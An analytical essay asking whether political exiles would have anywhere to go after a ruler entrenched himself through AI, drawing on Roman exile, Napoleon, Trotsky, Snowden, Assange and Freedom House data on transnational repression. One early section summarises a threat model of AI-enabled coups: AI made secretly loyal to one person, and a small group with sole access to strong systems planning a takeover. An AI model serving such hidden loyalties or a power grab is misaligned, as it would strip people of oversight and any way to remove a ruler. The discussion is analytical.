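# Whether any outside refuge would exist after global or hegemonic AI entrenchment

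## What exiles have needed from the outside world

Political exiles are people who live outside their own country because its government would imprison, kill or silence them at home. Many stay politically active abroad. Irish emigrants in the United States organised against British rule in the 1850s, and much of the Bolshevik leadership spent years in western Europe before 1917. Some exiles form a government in exile. *Stateless Contenders and The Global Mythology* (Shain, 1990) defines such bodies as opposition groups that struggle from outside their home territory to overthrow and replace the regime there. *Who is a legitimate government in exile?* (Talmon, 1999) counts about seventy-five bodies in exile that claimed to be governments during the twentieth century. Other states recognised more than half of them.

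All of this depends on exiles having somewhere to go. Writers on AI have recently described ways a ruler could use it to make himself impossible to remove. If that ruler governed the world's most powerful state, ran a company that operated in every country, or belonged to a coalition that owned most of the world's computing power, it is unclear which government could still take in his opponents, or what they could do once they arrived.

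### Terms

A *refuge* is a place beyond a regime's effective control where its opponents can live, whether or not they can also act against the regime from there. A *host* is a state that admits those opponents and declines to hand them over or silence them. A *rival* is a state strong enough to resist the regime's pressure, whether or not it admits any exiles. Britain in 1940 was both a host and a rival, but many states have been only one. *Reach* is a regime's ability to harm, isolate or recover people who live under another government. Exiles have long faced this threat, and *The Frontier of Loyalty* (Shain 2005) devotes a chapter to the measures regimes take against them, which include kidnapping, assassination and diplomatic pressure on the host.

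*Entrenchment* is a condition in which the means that used to remove rulers, including elections, courts, mutinies, general strikes and palace coups, no longer work. An entrenched ruler may still be vulnerable to a foreign army or to something new, so entrenchment is a weaker condition than "lock-in", in which some feature of society has become predictably fixed for a very long time.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cost matters as much as skill because a ruler who wants to replace a hundred thousand officials has to be able to afford the replacements. *Compute* is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. The amount of compute a person or government controls limits how many AI workers they can run at once. Unlike software, a data centre sits in a particular country, where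 somebody can own it or cut off its power.

### How AI could entrench a ruler

Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers have to be willing to fire, police to make arrests, and officials to do the paperwork of repression, and rulers have fallen when enough of these people refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis of how a small group could seize a state, starts from this dependence and argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove it. By this it means AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots that do a soldier's job. Such systems could be built to be loyal to one person, who would not have to earn and keep their loyalty as rulers do with human subordinates.

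Strikes and civil disobedience would lose most of their force, because AI would carry on the strikers' work. The ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him take power, leaving no inner circle to turn on him. He would not need to automate the whole army first, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Forethought describes two other routes to seizing power. A company executive could have AI systems made secretly loyal to him before the army or the government buys them, and a few people with sole access to the strongest systems could use them to plan a takeover or hack existing military machines.

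These claims hold only if AI advances well beyond what existed when the analysis came out in April 2025. The routes that rely on loyal AI systems also require armies and ministries to deploy them. Forethought expects pressure to make such systems follow the law, and believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels.

Most of the argument concerns control inside a country, and replacing the police with loyal machines does not in itself send those machines across the border after exiles. But it does damage one of the two ways exiles have hoped to win, which are persuading people at home to stop obeying and bringing in force from outside. A conscript can hear a broadcast and desert. Without conscripts, exiles would have to rely almost entirely on outside force.

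### What came from abroad

Exiles first need physical safety, and a border can provide much of it. A government commands far more force than anyone else on its own territory but cannot easily use it where another government is sovereign. Salehyan (2006), in *Rebels Without Borders*, based an account of civil war on this limit. One of his cases is Liberia, where Charles Taylor began a rebellion in December 1989 with a few dozen lightly armed men against President Samuel Doe's thousands of troops. Taylor's men launched their first attacks from neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire and could retreat across the border, which let them evade Doe's forces long enough to gather support. Within a year Doe had lost power and been killed.

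To find out how common this was, Salehyan examined the rebel groups in a standard dataset of armed conflicts since the Second World War, excluding military coups. He found reliable information on 291 groups, of which 159 (55%) had some presence in another state. Of those 159, 99 had an extensive presence, meaning major operations and bases that lasted a substantial time, and the other 60 used foreign territory in a limited or sporadic way. In *Transnational Rebels*, Salehyan also ran a separate statistical test on civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999 and found that wars last longer when rebels have bases abroad.

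The 55% covers only armed groups that fought hard enough to enter a conflict dataset, so it omits exiles who only published and organised, and those whom the regime caught at the border. It also counts the use of foreign land whether or not the government there agreed. Salehyan argues that neighbours end up with foreign rebels on their soil when they are hostile to the regime next door or too weak to keep the rebels out. A state that is too weak to keep them out is hardly a host in the sense above, and it would probably not hold out against a far stronger regime that wanted the exiles back. Rebels whose war lasts longer may also still lose it.

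The second need is legal standing, without which an exile is a private person whom the host shelters as a favour. Talmon notes that a government in exile that other states accept as legitimate can bind its state, dispose of the state's assets abroad, protect its nationals and represent it in court. Most importantly, it can consent to armed intervention against whoever holds the territory. Under international law, a government driven out by an illegal invasion is strongly presumed to still represent its people, even if it had ruled by decree, as Kuwait's had in 1990. A government formed in exile must first show that it has a substantial following.

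An AI-entrenched regime could fall between these cases. Suppose an elected president replaces his officials and soldiers with systems that answer only to him, and then ignores the next election. He was already the government, so he has not expelled one, and his opponents would arrive abroad with no presumption in their favour. They would be better placed if he had ousted an elected predecessor. Britain went on recognising President Kabbah of Sierra Leone after the coup of 1997, until he regained power the following year. Shain puts less weight on the law than Talmon does. In his account, governments grant and withdraw recognition to suit their own interests and justify it on principle afterwards, so an exile's standing would last only as long as it served those interests.

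Exiles also need money, because they usually lose what they had when they leave home. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition* says that exile strips activists of material resources and can damage their legitimacy with ordinary citizens, which is why regimes sometimes choose it as a punishment. Emigrant communities replace some of the lost resources, and foreign governments have often supplied much of the rest to groups that fight. *Large N Analysis in the Study of Conflict* (2019) cites figures from the Dangerous Companions Project showing that almost 60% of 454 armed groups that fought their governments after 1945 had military, material or logistical support from outside states. *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) found that groups were more likely to get such support if the government they were fighting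 had an international rival, and if they were moderately strong. The weakest exiles, who presumably need support most, are therefore less likely to get it.

Exiles have also needed to communicate with people at home. Charles de Gaulle had no legal claim to govern France in 1940, but his broadcasts did much to give him a political one. Ruhollah Khomeini campaigned against the Shah of Iran from abroad before replacing him. A host can provide a transmitter or a printing press, or just let exiles use their telephones without interference, but whether anyone at home receives the message depends on how well the regime can block it and how severely it punishes listeners.

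Exiles need an outside power able to press or defeat the regime, and this is the need they are least able to meet themselves. Shain writes that foreign patrons have given exiles money, equipment and arms, and in the most extreme cases have intervened directly to install them in office. He adds that the amount of help always depends on the patron's own position and on how useful the exiles are as pawns. The Iranian Mujahedeen, who fought the Islamic Republic from Iraqi soil, announced in July 1988 that they planned to set up a government in exile with Saddam Hussein's permission. A week later Iran accepted a ceasefire resolution, and Iraq promptly sacrificed the Mujahedeen's interests to the settlement.

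Finally, exiles need time. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories of Exile Movements* (2025) observes that the longer a regime lasts, the longer its exiles must hold out. Return generally comes with political change at home. Latin American exiles mostly went back fairly soon, because military governments in the region were frequent but short-lived. A host can renew visas for fifty years, but it can't supply that political change. Waiting makes sense only if the regime can fall, which entrenchment puts in doubt.

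A host country acting alone can give exiles shelter, legal standing in its courts, a place to speak from and perhaps a modest income. Force has to come from a rival of the regime they fled, and usually only a rival can provide large sums of money or recognition that third countries take seriously. Even shelter may depend indirectly on a rival, if the host can refuse that regime's demands only because a stronger state protects it.

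### London after 1940

The governments that gathered in London during the Second World War had nearly everything on this list. Germany had overrun their countries, and Britain treated the exiled authorities of Poland, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia as if they still ruled. By Shain's account, they could keep their own armies, control their countries' assets abroad and try their nationals for certain offences, though they could not imprison anyone and relied on British courts to enforce their decrees. The aim was to hold their institutions and defeated armies together as a challenge to the occupier, and to have rulers ready for the day of victory. Victory came for most of them because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union beat Germany. The Polish government kept its refuge in London but lost its allies' backing. Stalin broke off relations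 with it in 1943 and, as the Red Army moved into Poland, set up a Polish government of his own. Churchill and Roosevelt gave way at Yalta in 1945, and Britain and the United States eventually recognised Stalin's candidates. Nobody expelled the London Poles, who were still there and still claiming to be the government of Poland when Shain wrote more than forty years later.

### The Baltic legations

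Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had much less. The Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940, and no foreign army came to free them. But the United States and Britain never accepted the annexation and continued to receive the former governments' diplomats. The Latvian and Lithuanian legations in Washington stayed open for half a century. Shortly before the Soviet Union broke up, Shain described a group of ageing representatives whom the two governments still recognised and funded. On Talmon's reading, illegal annexation does not end a state's legal existence. The legations could not force the Soviet Union to do anything, but they helped preserve the three countries' claim to be old states resuming their independence when it broke up in 1991. The arrangement cost little, but it still depended on the Soviet Union having a rival, the United States, that was strong enough to ignore Moscow's objections.

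### Three uses of a refuge

A refuge can keep exiles alive, preserve their legal claim to govern and the memory of what their country was, and serve as a base from which they help bring the regime down. London did all three for the Norwegians, but only the first two for the Poles after Yalta. The Baltic legations only preserved a claim, while Taylor's foothold in Côte d'Ivoire served almost solely as a base.

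The three uses require different things of the outside world. Survival requires only that the exiles live beyond the regime's reach. Preserving a claim also requires at least one government to keep refusing to recognise the regime after refusal becomes inconvenient, and younger people to take over from those who remember. The Spanish Republican government in exile lasted until the 1977 elections, but it had lost most of its limited recognition long before, once the Cold War made General Franco, the dictator who had defeated it, useful to the Western powers. Reversal requires the most, because it depends on a power willing to act and a regime that can fall.

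AI entrenchment would most affect the chance that a regime eventually ends, which is what makes an exile's claim worth preserving. In 1960 a Baltic diplomat had little reason to expect Soviet rule to end in his lifetime. But the Soviet Union depended on soldiers and officials who could lose heart, and in August 1991, when the organisers of a hard-line coup sent troops into Moscow, some of those troops refused to act for them. If one man ruled through machines that obeyed him, his opponents might have no such opportunity.

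## Hosts without rivals, rivals without hosts, and neither

Exiles can run out of places to go if every government refuses to admit them, or if no government is strong enough to resist the regime that wants them back. One can happen without the other, as the London Poles found after Yalta. Considering hosts and rivals separately gives four combinations, each with a historical case.

| | Some state can resist the regime | No state can resist the regime |
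|---|---|---|
| Some state will take the exile | Allied governments in London, 1940 | Condemned Romans in neighbouring cities, second century BC |
| No state will take the exile | A deported Bolshevik leader seeking a visa in western Europe, 1929 | The Roman Empire under its worst emperors |

The availability of hosts can change over time. In the second century BC, Rome's exiles had willing hosts a day's walk from the city, but two hundred years later, on the usual account, they had none anywhere.

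### Rome before the emperors

Polybius, a Greek who came to Rome as a hostage in the 160s BC and wrote its history, praises a Roman custom in book 6, chapter 14. The Roman people tried capital cases by voting tribe by tribe, and until the last tribe had voted, the accused could leave openly and go into exile. He was then safe in any city that had a sworn treaty with Rome, including Naples, Praeneste and Tibur (now Tivoli), which is about twenty miles from the Forum.

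None of these cities could have held out against Rome, and by the middle of the century no other Mediterranean power could have protected them. The exiles were safe because Rome chose to leave them alone. Kelly's *A History of Exile in the Roman Republic* treats exile in this period as a step a citizen took to avoid a penalty. The exile kept his life but little else. The custom presumably suited the men who ran Rome, since it removed a disgraced colleague without bloodshed and any of them might need it one day.

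Rome's Italian allies rebelled in 91 BC, starting the Social War, which Rome ended largely by making them citizens. Tibur and Naples became part of the Roman state, so Romans could no longer leave it by fleeing there. From then on, according to *A History of Exile in the Roman Republic*, fugitives had to find homes outside Italy. Many chose western Greece or Dyrrachium, on the coast of what is now Albania, where news from Rome still arrived quickly. They had no foreign patron, but they had reason to follow the news, because their friends at home might gain power and recall them. Two earlier exiles, Publius Popillius and Metellus Numidicus, had returned when instability at Rome gave them an opening, and the party violence of the following decades made recall more likely.

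That hope depended on there being a next round. By September 46 BC Julius Caesar had beaten most of his enemies in a civil war, and only he could let exiles return. Cicero wrote that month to Marcus Marcellus, a former consul who had sided against Caesar and was living at Mytilene, on Lesbos (*Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 4*). He told Marcellus that wherever he went, he would be in the power of the man he was fleeing, because Caesar's power now extended over the whole world.

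### The emperor's prison

Gibbon used Cicero's remark in *The History of The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776) to close a description of how the Roman upper class lived without refuge under emperors such as Tiberius, Nero and Domitian. He thought these people more wretched than the victims of any other tyranny, partly because they remembered freedom and partly because they could not escape. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's day, a tyrant's enemy could cross into the next state. But once the whole Roman empire belonged to one man, Gibbon wrote, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies".

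He reasoned that a fugitive would first have to cross a vast extent of Roman land and sea without being recognised and seized. Beyond the frontier he would find ocean, desert, or hostile peoples whose language he did not know. He might also find kings who depended on Rome and would gladly hand him over in return for the emperor's protection. These kings are the most instructive case because they had borders and courts of their own, and so would have looked like hosts, but they depended on Rome too much to refuse it.

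Under the emperors, exile changed from a way of escaping Roman law into confinement at a place the emperor chose. The historian Cassius Dio reports that in AD 12 Augustus restricted exiles to islands at least fifty miles from the mainland, with a few exceptions, and limited how many slaves and ships they could keep. The magazine Historia says he had already held his daughter Julia on the island of Pandateria from 2 BC, later moving her to the town of Regium under looser conditions. A Warwick doctoral thesis, *exile, politics and personal experience from 58 BC to AD 68* (1996), argues that the punishment grew steadily harsher from the end of the Republic until it became a "despotic tool". When Augustus sent the poet Ovid to Tomi, on the Black Sea, he seems to have simply ordered him to go. Gibbon thought guards were unnecessary in such a case because there was nowhere to run.

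### Gaps in the prison

Gibbon's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. Cicero told Marcellus that Caesar's power reached everywhere because he wanted to persuade him to come home, since a man who could be free nowhere might as well live in his own house. The claim was also not quite true, because Pompey's sons were then raising an army against Caesar in Spain. Marcellus had lived unmolested at Mytilene since Pompey's defeat, and Caesar soon agreed to his return. Marcellus set out the following spring, but one of his companions murdered him at Piraeus, the port of Athens.

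The largest omission is Parthia, the empire that ruled Mesopotamia and Iran and fought Rome on roughly equal terms. Quintus Labienus went there to seek help for Caesar's assassins and stayed on after their defeat in 42 BC. Two years later he returned with a Parthian army and overran Syria and much of Asia Minor before the Romans killed him. Parthia was thus both a host to him and a rival to Rome. The Parthians were still receiving fugitives under the emperors. Suetonius, the biographer of the Caesars, says that in his own youth, in the 80s AD, they strongly supported a man claiming to be Nero and surrendered him very reluctantly. The surrender suggests that an exile could not fully rely on Parthian protection.

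In this passage Gibbon mentions Parthia only in a footnote, about a Roman knight who tried to flee there under Tiberius and got no further than the straits of Sicily. Gibbon says the emperor thought the example so harmless that he did not punish the man. But according to Tacitus, Gibbon's source, Tiberius put the knight under guard, and he survived because people forgot about him. The story supports Gibbon on the difficulty of the journey, but it also shows that at least one well-placed Roman thought Parthia could be a refuge.

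Inside the empire the state could send orders quickly. The imperial post had stations five or six miles apart, with forty horses at each station, and a rider could cover a hundred miles in a day. Finding a fugitive was much harder. Gibbon's next chapter tells of Manilius, the secretary of a failed rebel, who stayed hidden for several years, and of Maternus, a deserter who led a small army of robbers through Gaul and Spain. When the governors surrounded Maternus, he told his men to scatter, cross the Alps in disguise and meet in Rome, where he planned to kill the emperor Commodus during a festival. His men were already in the streets of Rome when a jealous accomplice betrayed him.

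Neither man was a senator. Senators had well-known faces, wealth tied up in land, and a duty to ask permission before leaving Italy for most destinations, so Gibbon's description fits them better than it fits a deserter. Hiding is also a poor substitute for a host. It kept Manilius alive, but he could not have published anything against the emperor without exposing himself. Hiding worked because officials had few means of identifying a stranger, a weakness that AI surveillance would be well suited to removing.

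### A shrinking outside

Napoleon came close to closing Europe in the same way. The novelist and critic Germaine de Staël describes this in her memoir *Ten Years' Exile*. Napoleon banned her from Paris in 1803. In 1810 his police destroyed the printed copies of her book on Germany, and she went back to her family's house at Coppet, on the Swiss side of Lake Geneva. Switzerland was independent in name, but the French prefect in Geneva kept watch on her, and Napoleon banished friends who visited her. She writes that she spent her time studying the map of Europe to find a way out, and compares this to Napoleon studying it to become Europe's master.

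She wanted to reach England, less than five hundred miles away, but France controlled the ports in between. On 23 May 1812 she left the house as if for an afternoon drive and went east. Austria let her through, though its emperor was Napoleon's father-in-law and had just promised him troops, and police agents followed her across Moravia and Galicia. She entered Russia on 14 July. Napoleon's army had invaded three weeks earlier, so she had to travel to St Petersburg by way of Kiev and Moscow. From there she crossed to Sweden, where she stayed for about eight months, and she arrived in London in June 1813.

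By then she could find refuge only in Russia, Sweden and Britain, but that was enough. A London publisher brought out the book that the French police had destroyed. The allied armies forced Napoleon to abdicate in April 1814, and she returned to Paris the next month. Her hosts didn't have to share her liberal politics to take her in. Tsar Alexander, who ruled a country that still had serfdom, welcomed her because Napoleon was their common enemy.

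It was also fragile. In 1807 the same tsar had allied with Napoleon. If he had come to terms again when Moscow fell in September 1812, Sweden would have struggled to stay independent of France, and de Staël, who had just reached Stockholm, would still have been across the North Sea from Britain. The number of states willing to shelter her depended on the course of the war, which she could do very little to influence. Austria remained a sovereign state with an army and a foreign ministry, but it hurried her along under police escort, which suggests what the others might have done in defeat.

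### Rivals that turn exiles away

George Orwell imagined a world in which rival states had plenty of military power but offered exiles no refuge. His essay "You and the Atom Bomb", published in the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, argues that ordinary people and small nations have a chance against the strong when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, as the musket and the rifle were, but that power gathers in a few hands when it is expensive and hard to make. Because the atomic bomb was extremely expensive, Orwell expected two or three huge states to divide the world. He thought that none could conquer the others and that they would probably tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another. He feared that the result would be an age as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. AI fits neither case neatly, because few can afford the data centres needed to train the strongest systems,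 but a finished model is easy to copy.

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the novel he published four years later, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are permanently at war, and any one of them can hold off the other two. Each therefore has rivals it cannot conquer, yet nobody escapes from one to another. The three systems are nearly identical, and their rulers forbid ordinary people to meet foreigners or learn their languages, for fear that they would discover how similar life is abroad. Refuge abroad exists only in propaganda that helps Oceania's ruling Party, which suggests that its great enemy, Emmanuel Goldstein, may be living overseas in the pay of foreigners.

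The record is mostly against Orwell, because real rivals have tended to use one another's dissidents as a weapon. Salehyan and his colleagues found a link between international rivalry and support for rebels. In the Cold War that followed Orwell's essay, the United States and the Soviet Union each took in people who fled the other, and Washington paid eastern European exiles to broadcast to their home countries. But during the pact of 1939 to 1941 between Hitler and Stalin, the Soviet secret police handed German communists who had sought safety in Moscow back to Germany. One of them, Margarete Buber-Neumann, went from a Soviet labour camp to the concentration camp at Ravensbrück. The two states were at war sixteen months later. Rivals may stop hosting each other's opponents when they have a bargain to protect. They may also stop when they no longer expect to bring each other down and so have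 no use for an opposition in waiting, which is permanently the case for Orwell's superstates.

Rivals can also refuse an exile because they are afraid of him. Leon Trotsky, who had led the Bolshevik revolution alongside Lenin, lost the struggle for power to Stalin and was deported to Turkey in February 1929. In a chapter of *My Life* called "The Planet Without a Visa", he describes his attempts to get to western Europe. He applied to Germany after the president of its parliament suggested in a speech that the country might give him asylum. When an intermediary asked what restrictions he would accept, he offered to live in isolation outside Berlin and make no public speeches. He then agreed to come for medical treatment only. The German press reported that the government did not think him ill enough, and after two months Germany refused him.

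Other governments gave other reasons for refusing Trotsky. Norway's ministers said they could not guarantee his safety and that protecting him would cost too much. France pointed to an expulsion order from the tsar's time that nobody had cancelled. Britain's Labour home secretary, J. R. Clynes, told the House of Commons that the right of asylum was the state's right to admit whom it thought fit, and that no foreigner could claim entry against the country's interests. Trotsky is a sarcastic and partisan witness, but the parliamentary record confirms Clynes's statement.

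Britain and France could easily have defied Moscow in 1929. Moscow wanted Germany to refuse Trotsky asylum, according to him, but so did German and British conservatives, who thought him dangerous in his own right. He noticed that the Germans assumed he would give up politics, the condition Stalin had put to him a few months before. Yet Germany was already host to a community of Mensheviks, moderate socialists whom the Bolsheviks had driven out, who published a newspaper in Berlin attacking the Soviet government. Whether a willing host exists therefore depends on who is asking, as the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden found in 2013.

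The chapter's title also overstates his position, since he wrote the chapter on an island near Istanbul, and Turkey sheltered him for four years. France and Norway later relented and admitted him for a time, and in 1937 he moved to Mexico, a weak state far from Moscow. Volkov, in *my life*, recalls joining him there in August 1939, a year before one of Stalin's agents killed his grandfather.

### What each use requires

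An exile can survive with a host that no rival power protects, as long as the regime is indifferent to the exile. Marcellus at Mytilene and the condemned Romans at Tibur were alive because a stronger power had chosen not to pursue them, and it could have reversed that choice. If the regime wants the exile back, the host has to be strong, have a strong ally, or be so far away that pressuring it is not worth the trouble.

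Preserving a claim is harder for exiles who depend on the regime's tolerance, because they must say in public, year after year, that the regime has no right to rule. Tibur's exiles made no such claim, and the Baltic diplomats who did had American protection. People at home can sometimes keep a claim alive instead. When assassins killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, the Roman senate met, took "liberty" as its watchword and acted for forty-eight hours as the government of a free republic. Gibbon presents this as its first such attempt in seventy years. No exile community had kept the idea alive. But the senators had few soldiers and the palace guard had already chosen Claudius, so they gave in.

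A refuge can help bring down the regime only if there is both a host and a rival, and the rival wants these particular exiles to win. De Staël had a host and such a rival by 1813, as Labienus did in Parthia, though his side lost. A rival that shelters no exiles might still destroy the regime for its own reasons, but it would then decide who governs next, as Stalin did in Poland.

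## How a powerful state reaches people sheltered abroad

A weak host can keep an exile safe if the regime decides that recovering him is not worth the trouble. The trouble involved depends on the method. A failed assassination can put agents in prison and ruin relations with the host, while a policeman's visit to the exile's parents takes an afternoon. AI greatly reduces the trouble some of these methods involve and leaves others about the same.

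### What Freedom House has counted

Transnational repression is a government's use of force, threats or legal tools against its critics in other countries. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, keeps the most comprehensive data on it. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026) count 1,375 direct physical incidents between 2014 and 2025 in *Collaboration and Resistance*, and hold at least 54 governments responsible. The incidents took place in 107 host countries, according to Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, attributes more than 70% of the incidents to ten governments, led by China with 319 and Turkey with 160.

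In 2025 Freedom House recorded 126 incidents, 69 of them in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments helped one another catch dissidents. Another 14 took place in Europe and 10 in the Americas.

Researchers compile the database from news coverage and from reports by civil society groups and international organisations. They count assassinations, assaults, abductions, detentions, unlawful deportations and unexplained disappearances. They leave out online threats, spyware and pressure on relatives, which are hard to tally case by case, so the figures miss exiles who went quiet after a threat. Freedom House thinks it has probably found only a small fraction of the physical incidents as well. A single event can also greatly change a year's figure. Thailand sent forty Uyghur men back to China in February 2025, and if each man counts as one incident, they make up nearly a third of that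 year's total. The figures are therefore a poor guide to whether the problem is growing.

In more than half of the recorded incidents up to 2024 in which regimes targeted people abroad, the host government cooperated by acting on a politically motivated police notice, granting a doubtful extradition request, or letting foreign agents take someone away. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan also find that hosts with autocratic neighbours see more incidents than hosts among democracies. A border still offers a good deal of physical protection when the host government wants it to.

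### Killing and abduction

A regime that wants to kill someone in a country whose government objects has to find its target, get an armed person close to him and accept that the plot may fail in public. Iran has been trying to kidnap or kill a dissident in New York since at least 2020, according to American prosecutors. In October 2025 a US court sentenced two Russian mob leaders to 25 years each for a murder-for-hire plot on Iran's behalf. That month French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest the men suspected of planning to kill him. Few exiles get this kind of protection, and the rest have to pay for their own security.

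A state that kills someone abroad may face only a light penalty. After Saudi officials killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned 18 Saudis and one organisation, but Saudi Arabia remained an American partner.

Abduction is much easier if the host government helps. The Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye disappeared in November 2024 in Nairobi, where he had gone for a book launch. Kenya at first denied involvement. In May 2025 its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan officers had assisted the Ugandans, and officials defended the operation, citing the national interest and trade with Uganda. Besigye is now on trial for treason in Uganda.

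These operations relied on hired criminals and cooperative policemen, and AI has not replaced either. It can help find targets by matching a face in a crowd or working out where someone took a photograph. If armed robots of the kind Forethought describes became available, a regime could also do without hired gunmen. It would still be attacking someone on another state's territory, and the main risk would still be retaliation by that state and its allies. A ruler with no rivals would have less to fear from retaliation, whether or not he used robots.

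### Deportation, extradition and Interpol

A regime can often get the host country's officials to pursue an exile by accusing the exile of a crime. Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of its 196 member countries, can circulate the accusation as a Red Notice, a request to find and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol cannot arrest anyone, and each country decides how to respond. Interpol reviews the notices, but its rules require reviewers to presume that a member's submissions are reasonable, and it has only 45 people to check more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or over 220 each.

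Other countries therefore detain exiles for reasons that prove unjustified when reviewed. Kenyan police detained the Sudanese politician Yassir Arman at Nairobi airport in March 2025 on a notice from Sudan, then released him a day later when they recognised that it was political. Croatia detained Aya Niyazova, a Turkmen activist, because of a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her on the same notice three years later. Two Salvadoran lawyers living in Spain had to fight extradition before Spain gave them asylum in 2026. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan link 11 of the incidents in 2025 to Interpol.

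After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol added checks on Russian requests. Leaked files show that it still approved 90% of them, and that about half of the people who asked it to remove a Russian notice succeeded. The checks therefore let many bad requests through, though the share of all Russian notices that are political may be below half, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to complain.

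A government needs little more than an official's time to file a false accusation, and AI could reduce even that by producing plausible charges in any language within minutes. AI could also help Interpol's reviewers compare a charge with what is publicly known about the accused. Neither use would remove the presumption in the accuser's favour, which causes much of the trouble.

Sometimes a regime gets back people who fled it with almost no effort, and without asking, because the host country deports them for its own reasons. During its expansion of deportations in 2025, the United States sent home two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russian authorities arrested both on arrival. It also returned dozens of asylum-seekers to Iran on chartered flights, after letting Iranian consular staff visit them in detention to persuade them to go, according to an Iranian American legal group.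 Freedom House leaves people out of its data if it cannot establish what happened to them after deportation, so most of the people on those flights probably don't appear in it.

### Pressure on the host

Thailand held the forty Uyghur men in immigration detention for more than a decade, then sent them back even though other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that returning them avoided retaliation from China. In the following months, China pledged money for Thai agriculture, vehicle manufacturing and data industries. China may have had other motives for investing, but the minister's explanation shows that his government feared retaliation. The United States imposed visa restrictions on the Thai officials responsible after the men were already in China.

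Democracies respond to this kind of pressure too. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had given journalists secret documents about American surveillance, flew from Hong Kong to Moscow. The United States had charged him under its Espionage Act and revoked his passport, and he spent more than five weeks in the transit area of a Moscow airport. WikiLeaks, which was helping him, said he had asked 21 countries for asylum. Many refused or replied that he could apply only from their territory, which he could not reach without a passport. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, said Vice President Joe Biden had phoned and asked him to reject Snowden's request.

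On 2 July Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, left Moscow for home after saying publicly that he would consider an asylum request from Snowden. Bolivia said that France, Portugal, Italy and Spain then closed their airspace to his plane because of a rumour that Snowden was on board. The plane landed in Vienna and stayed overnight. Snowden was not on it, and France apologised. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela offered Snowden asylum within days, but if European governments would stop a president's plane to look for him, he had no safe way to reach any of those three countries.

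Russia let Snowden stay from 1 August 2013 and made him a citizen in 2022. It could do so because it was strong enough to ignore American objections. The main consequence was that President Obama cancelled a planned meeting with President Putin. Putin had at first said that Snowden would have to stop harming America if he wanted to stay, much as Stalin had required silence from Trotsky.

Some of the governments that refused Snowden did so because they agreed with the United States. They had extradition treaties and shared intelligence with it, and many of their officials thought he had committed a serious crime. Their refusals are therefore not evidence that Washington could force its allies to give up someone they wanted to protect. Still, a fugitive has far fewer possible hosts when the government seeking him has many allies, and without Russia Snowden would probably have ended up in an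 American court.

Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, chose a much weaker host, Ecuador. He entered its London embassy in June 2012 to avoid extradition to Sweden, where prosecutors wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences. He feared that Sweden would send him on to the United States. Correa's government granted him asylum that August but could not get him out of the building. British police guarded the doors around the clock for more than three years, at a cost of over £12 million.

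Correa left office in 2017. His successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted better relations with Washington and regarded Assange as a problem he had inherited. Two years later, on 11 April 2019, Ecuador withdrew the asylum Correa had offered and let British police into the embassy to arrest Assange. It said he had repeatedly broken the conditions of his stay. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States has the largest vote, had approved a $4.2 billion loan to Ecuador. Assange's supporters said the loan was given in exchange for the arrest. Ecuador denied any connection, and the timing alone doesn't prove either account. Assange spent five years in a British prison before a plea deal with the United States let him go home to Australia in 2024.

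AI could change what a state can offer or threaten when it presses another government about people sheltering there, though it does little to make contacting that government easier. A state whose neighbours depended on its AI could threaten to cut off their access.

### Sanctions on the judges of the International Criminal Court

The United States has recently used sanctions to make life difficult for people in allied countries, without sending anyone after them or asking the host governments for anything. It sanctioned judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The judges remain free and in office, and several have criticised the sanctions in public. They are not exiles, but a regime could use sanctions against its exiled opponents in the same way.

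The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court and denies that the court has any right to try Americans or Israelis. The court says it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member state's territory. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which allows the government to freeze the American assets of people who take part in cases against Americans or Israelis and forbids American people and companies to provide them with services. The government first sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The first batch of judges, sanctioned in June 2025, included Beti Hohler of Slovenia. Kimberly Prost of Canada and Nicolas Guillou of France followed on 20 August.

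Guillou had authorised arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Corlin reports in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* that Guillou can no longer use most credit cards or digital services. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American travel company, and received a cancellation a few hours later. Even an online order from a European shop can fail if an American firm such as UPS handles the delivery.

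Hohler told members of the European Parliament that she lost all her credit cards at once, along with her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts (*Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*). The day after she was put on the sanctions list, a European bank where she had been a customer for decades announced that it would close her account, and it did so within days. Banks have also rejected euro transfers between European accounts. The sanctions also affect relatives, and she said some of the sanctioned officials' children had lost visas and opportunities to study or work.

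Prost's losses are less well documented. Fredly (2026) reports in *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges* that Prost had a bank account frozen in New York, and that she and two fellow judges told an American court they could not use their credit cards or get banking services. The judges called the sanctions "tantamount to the financial death penalty".

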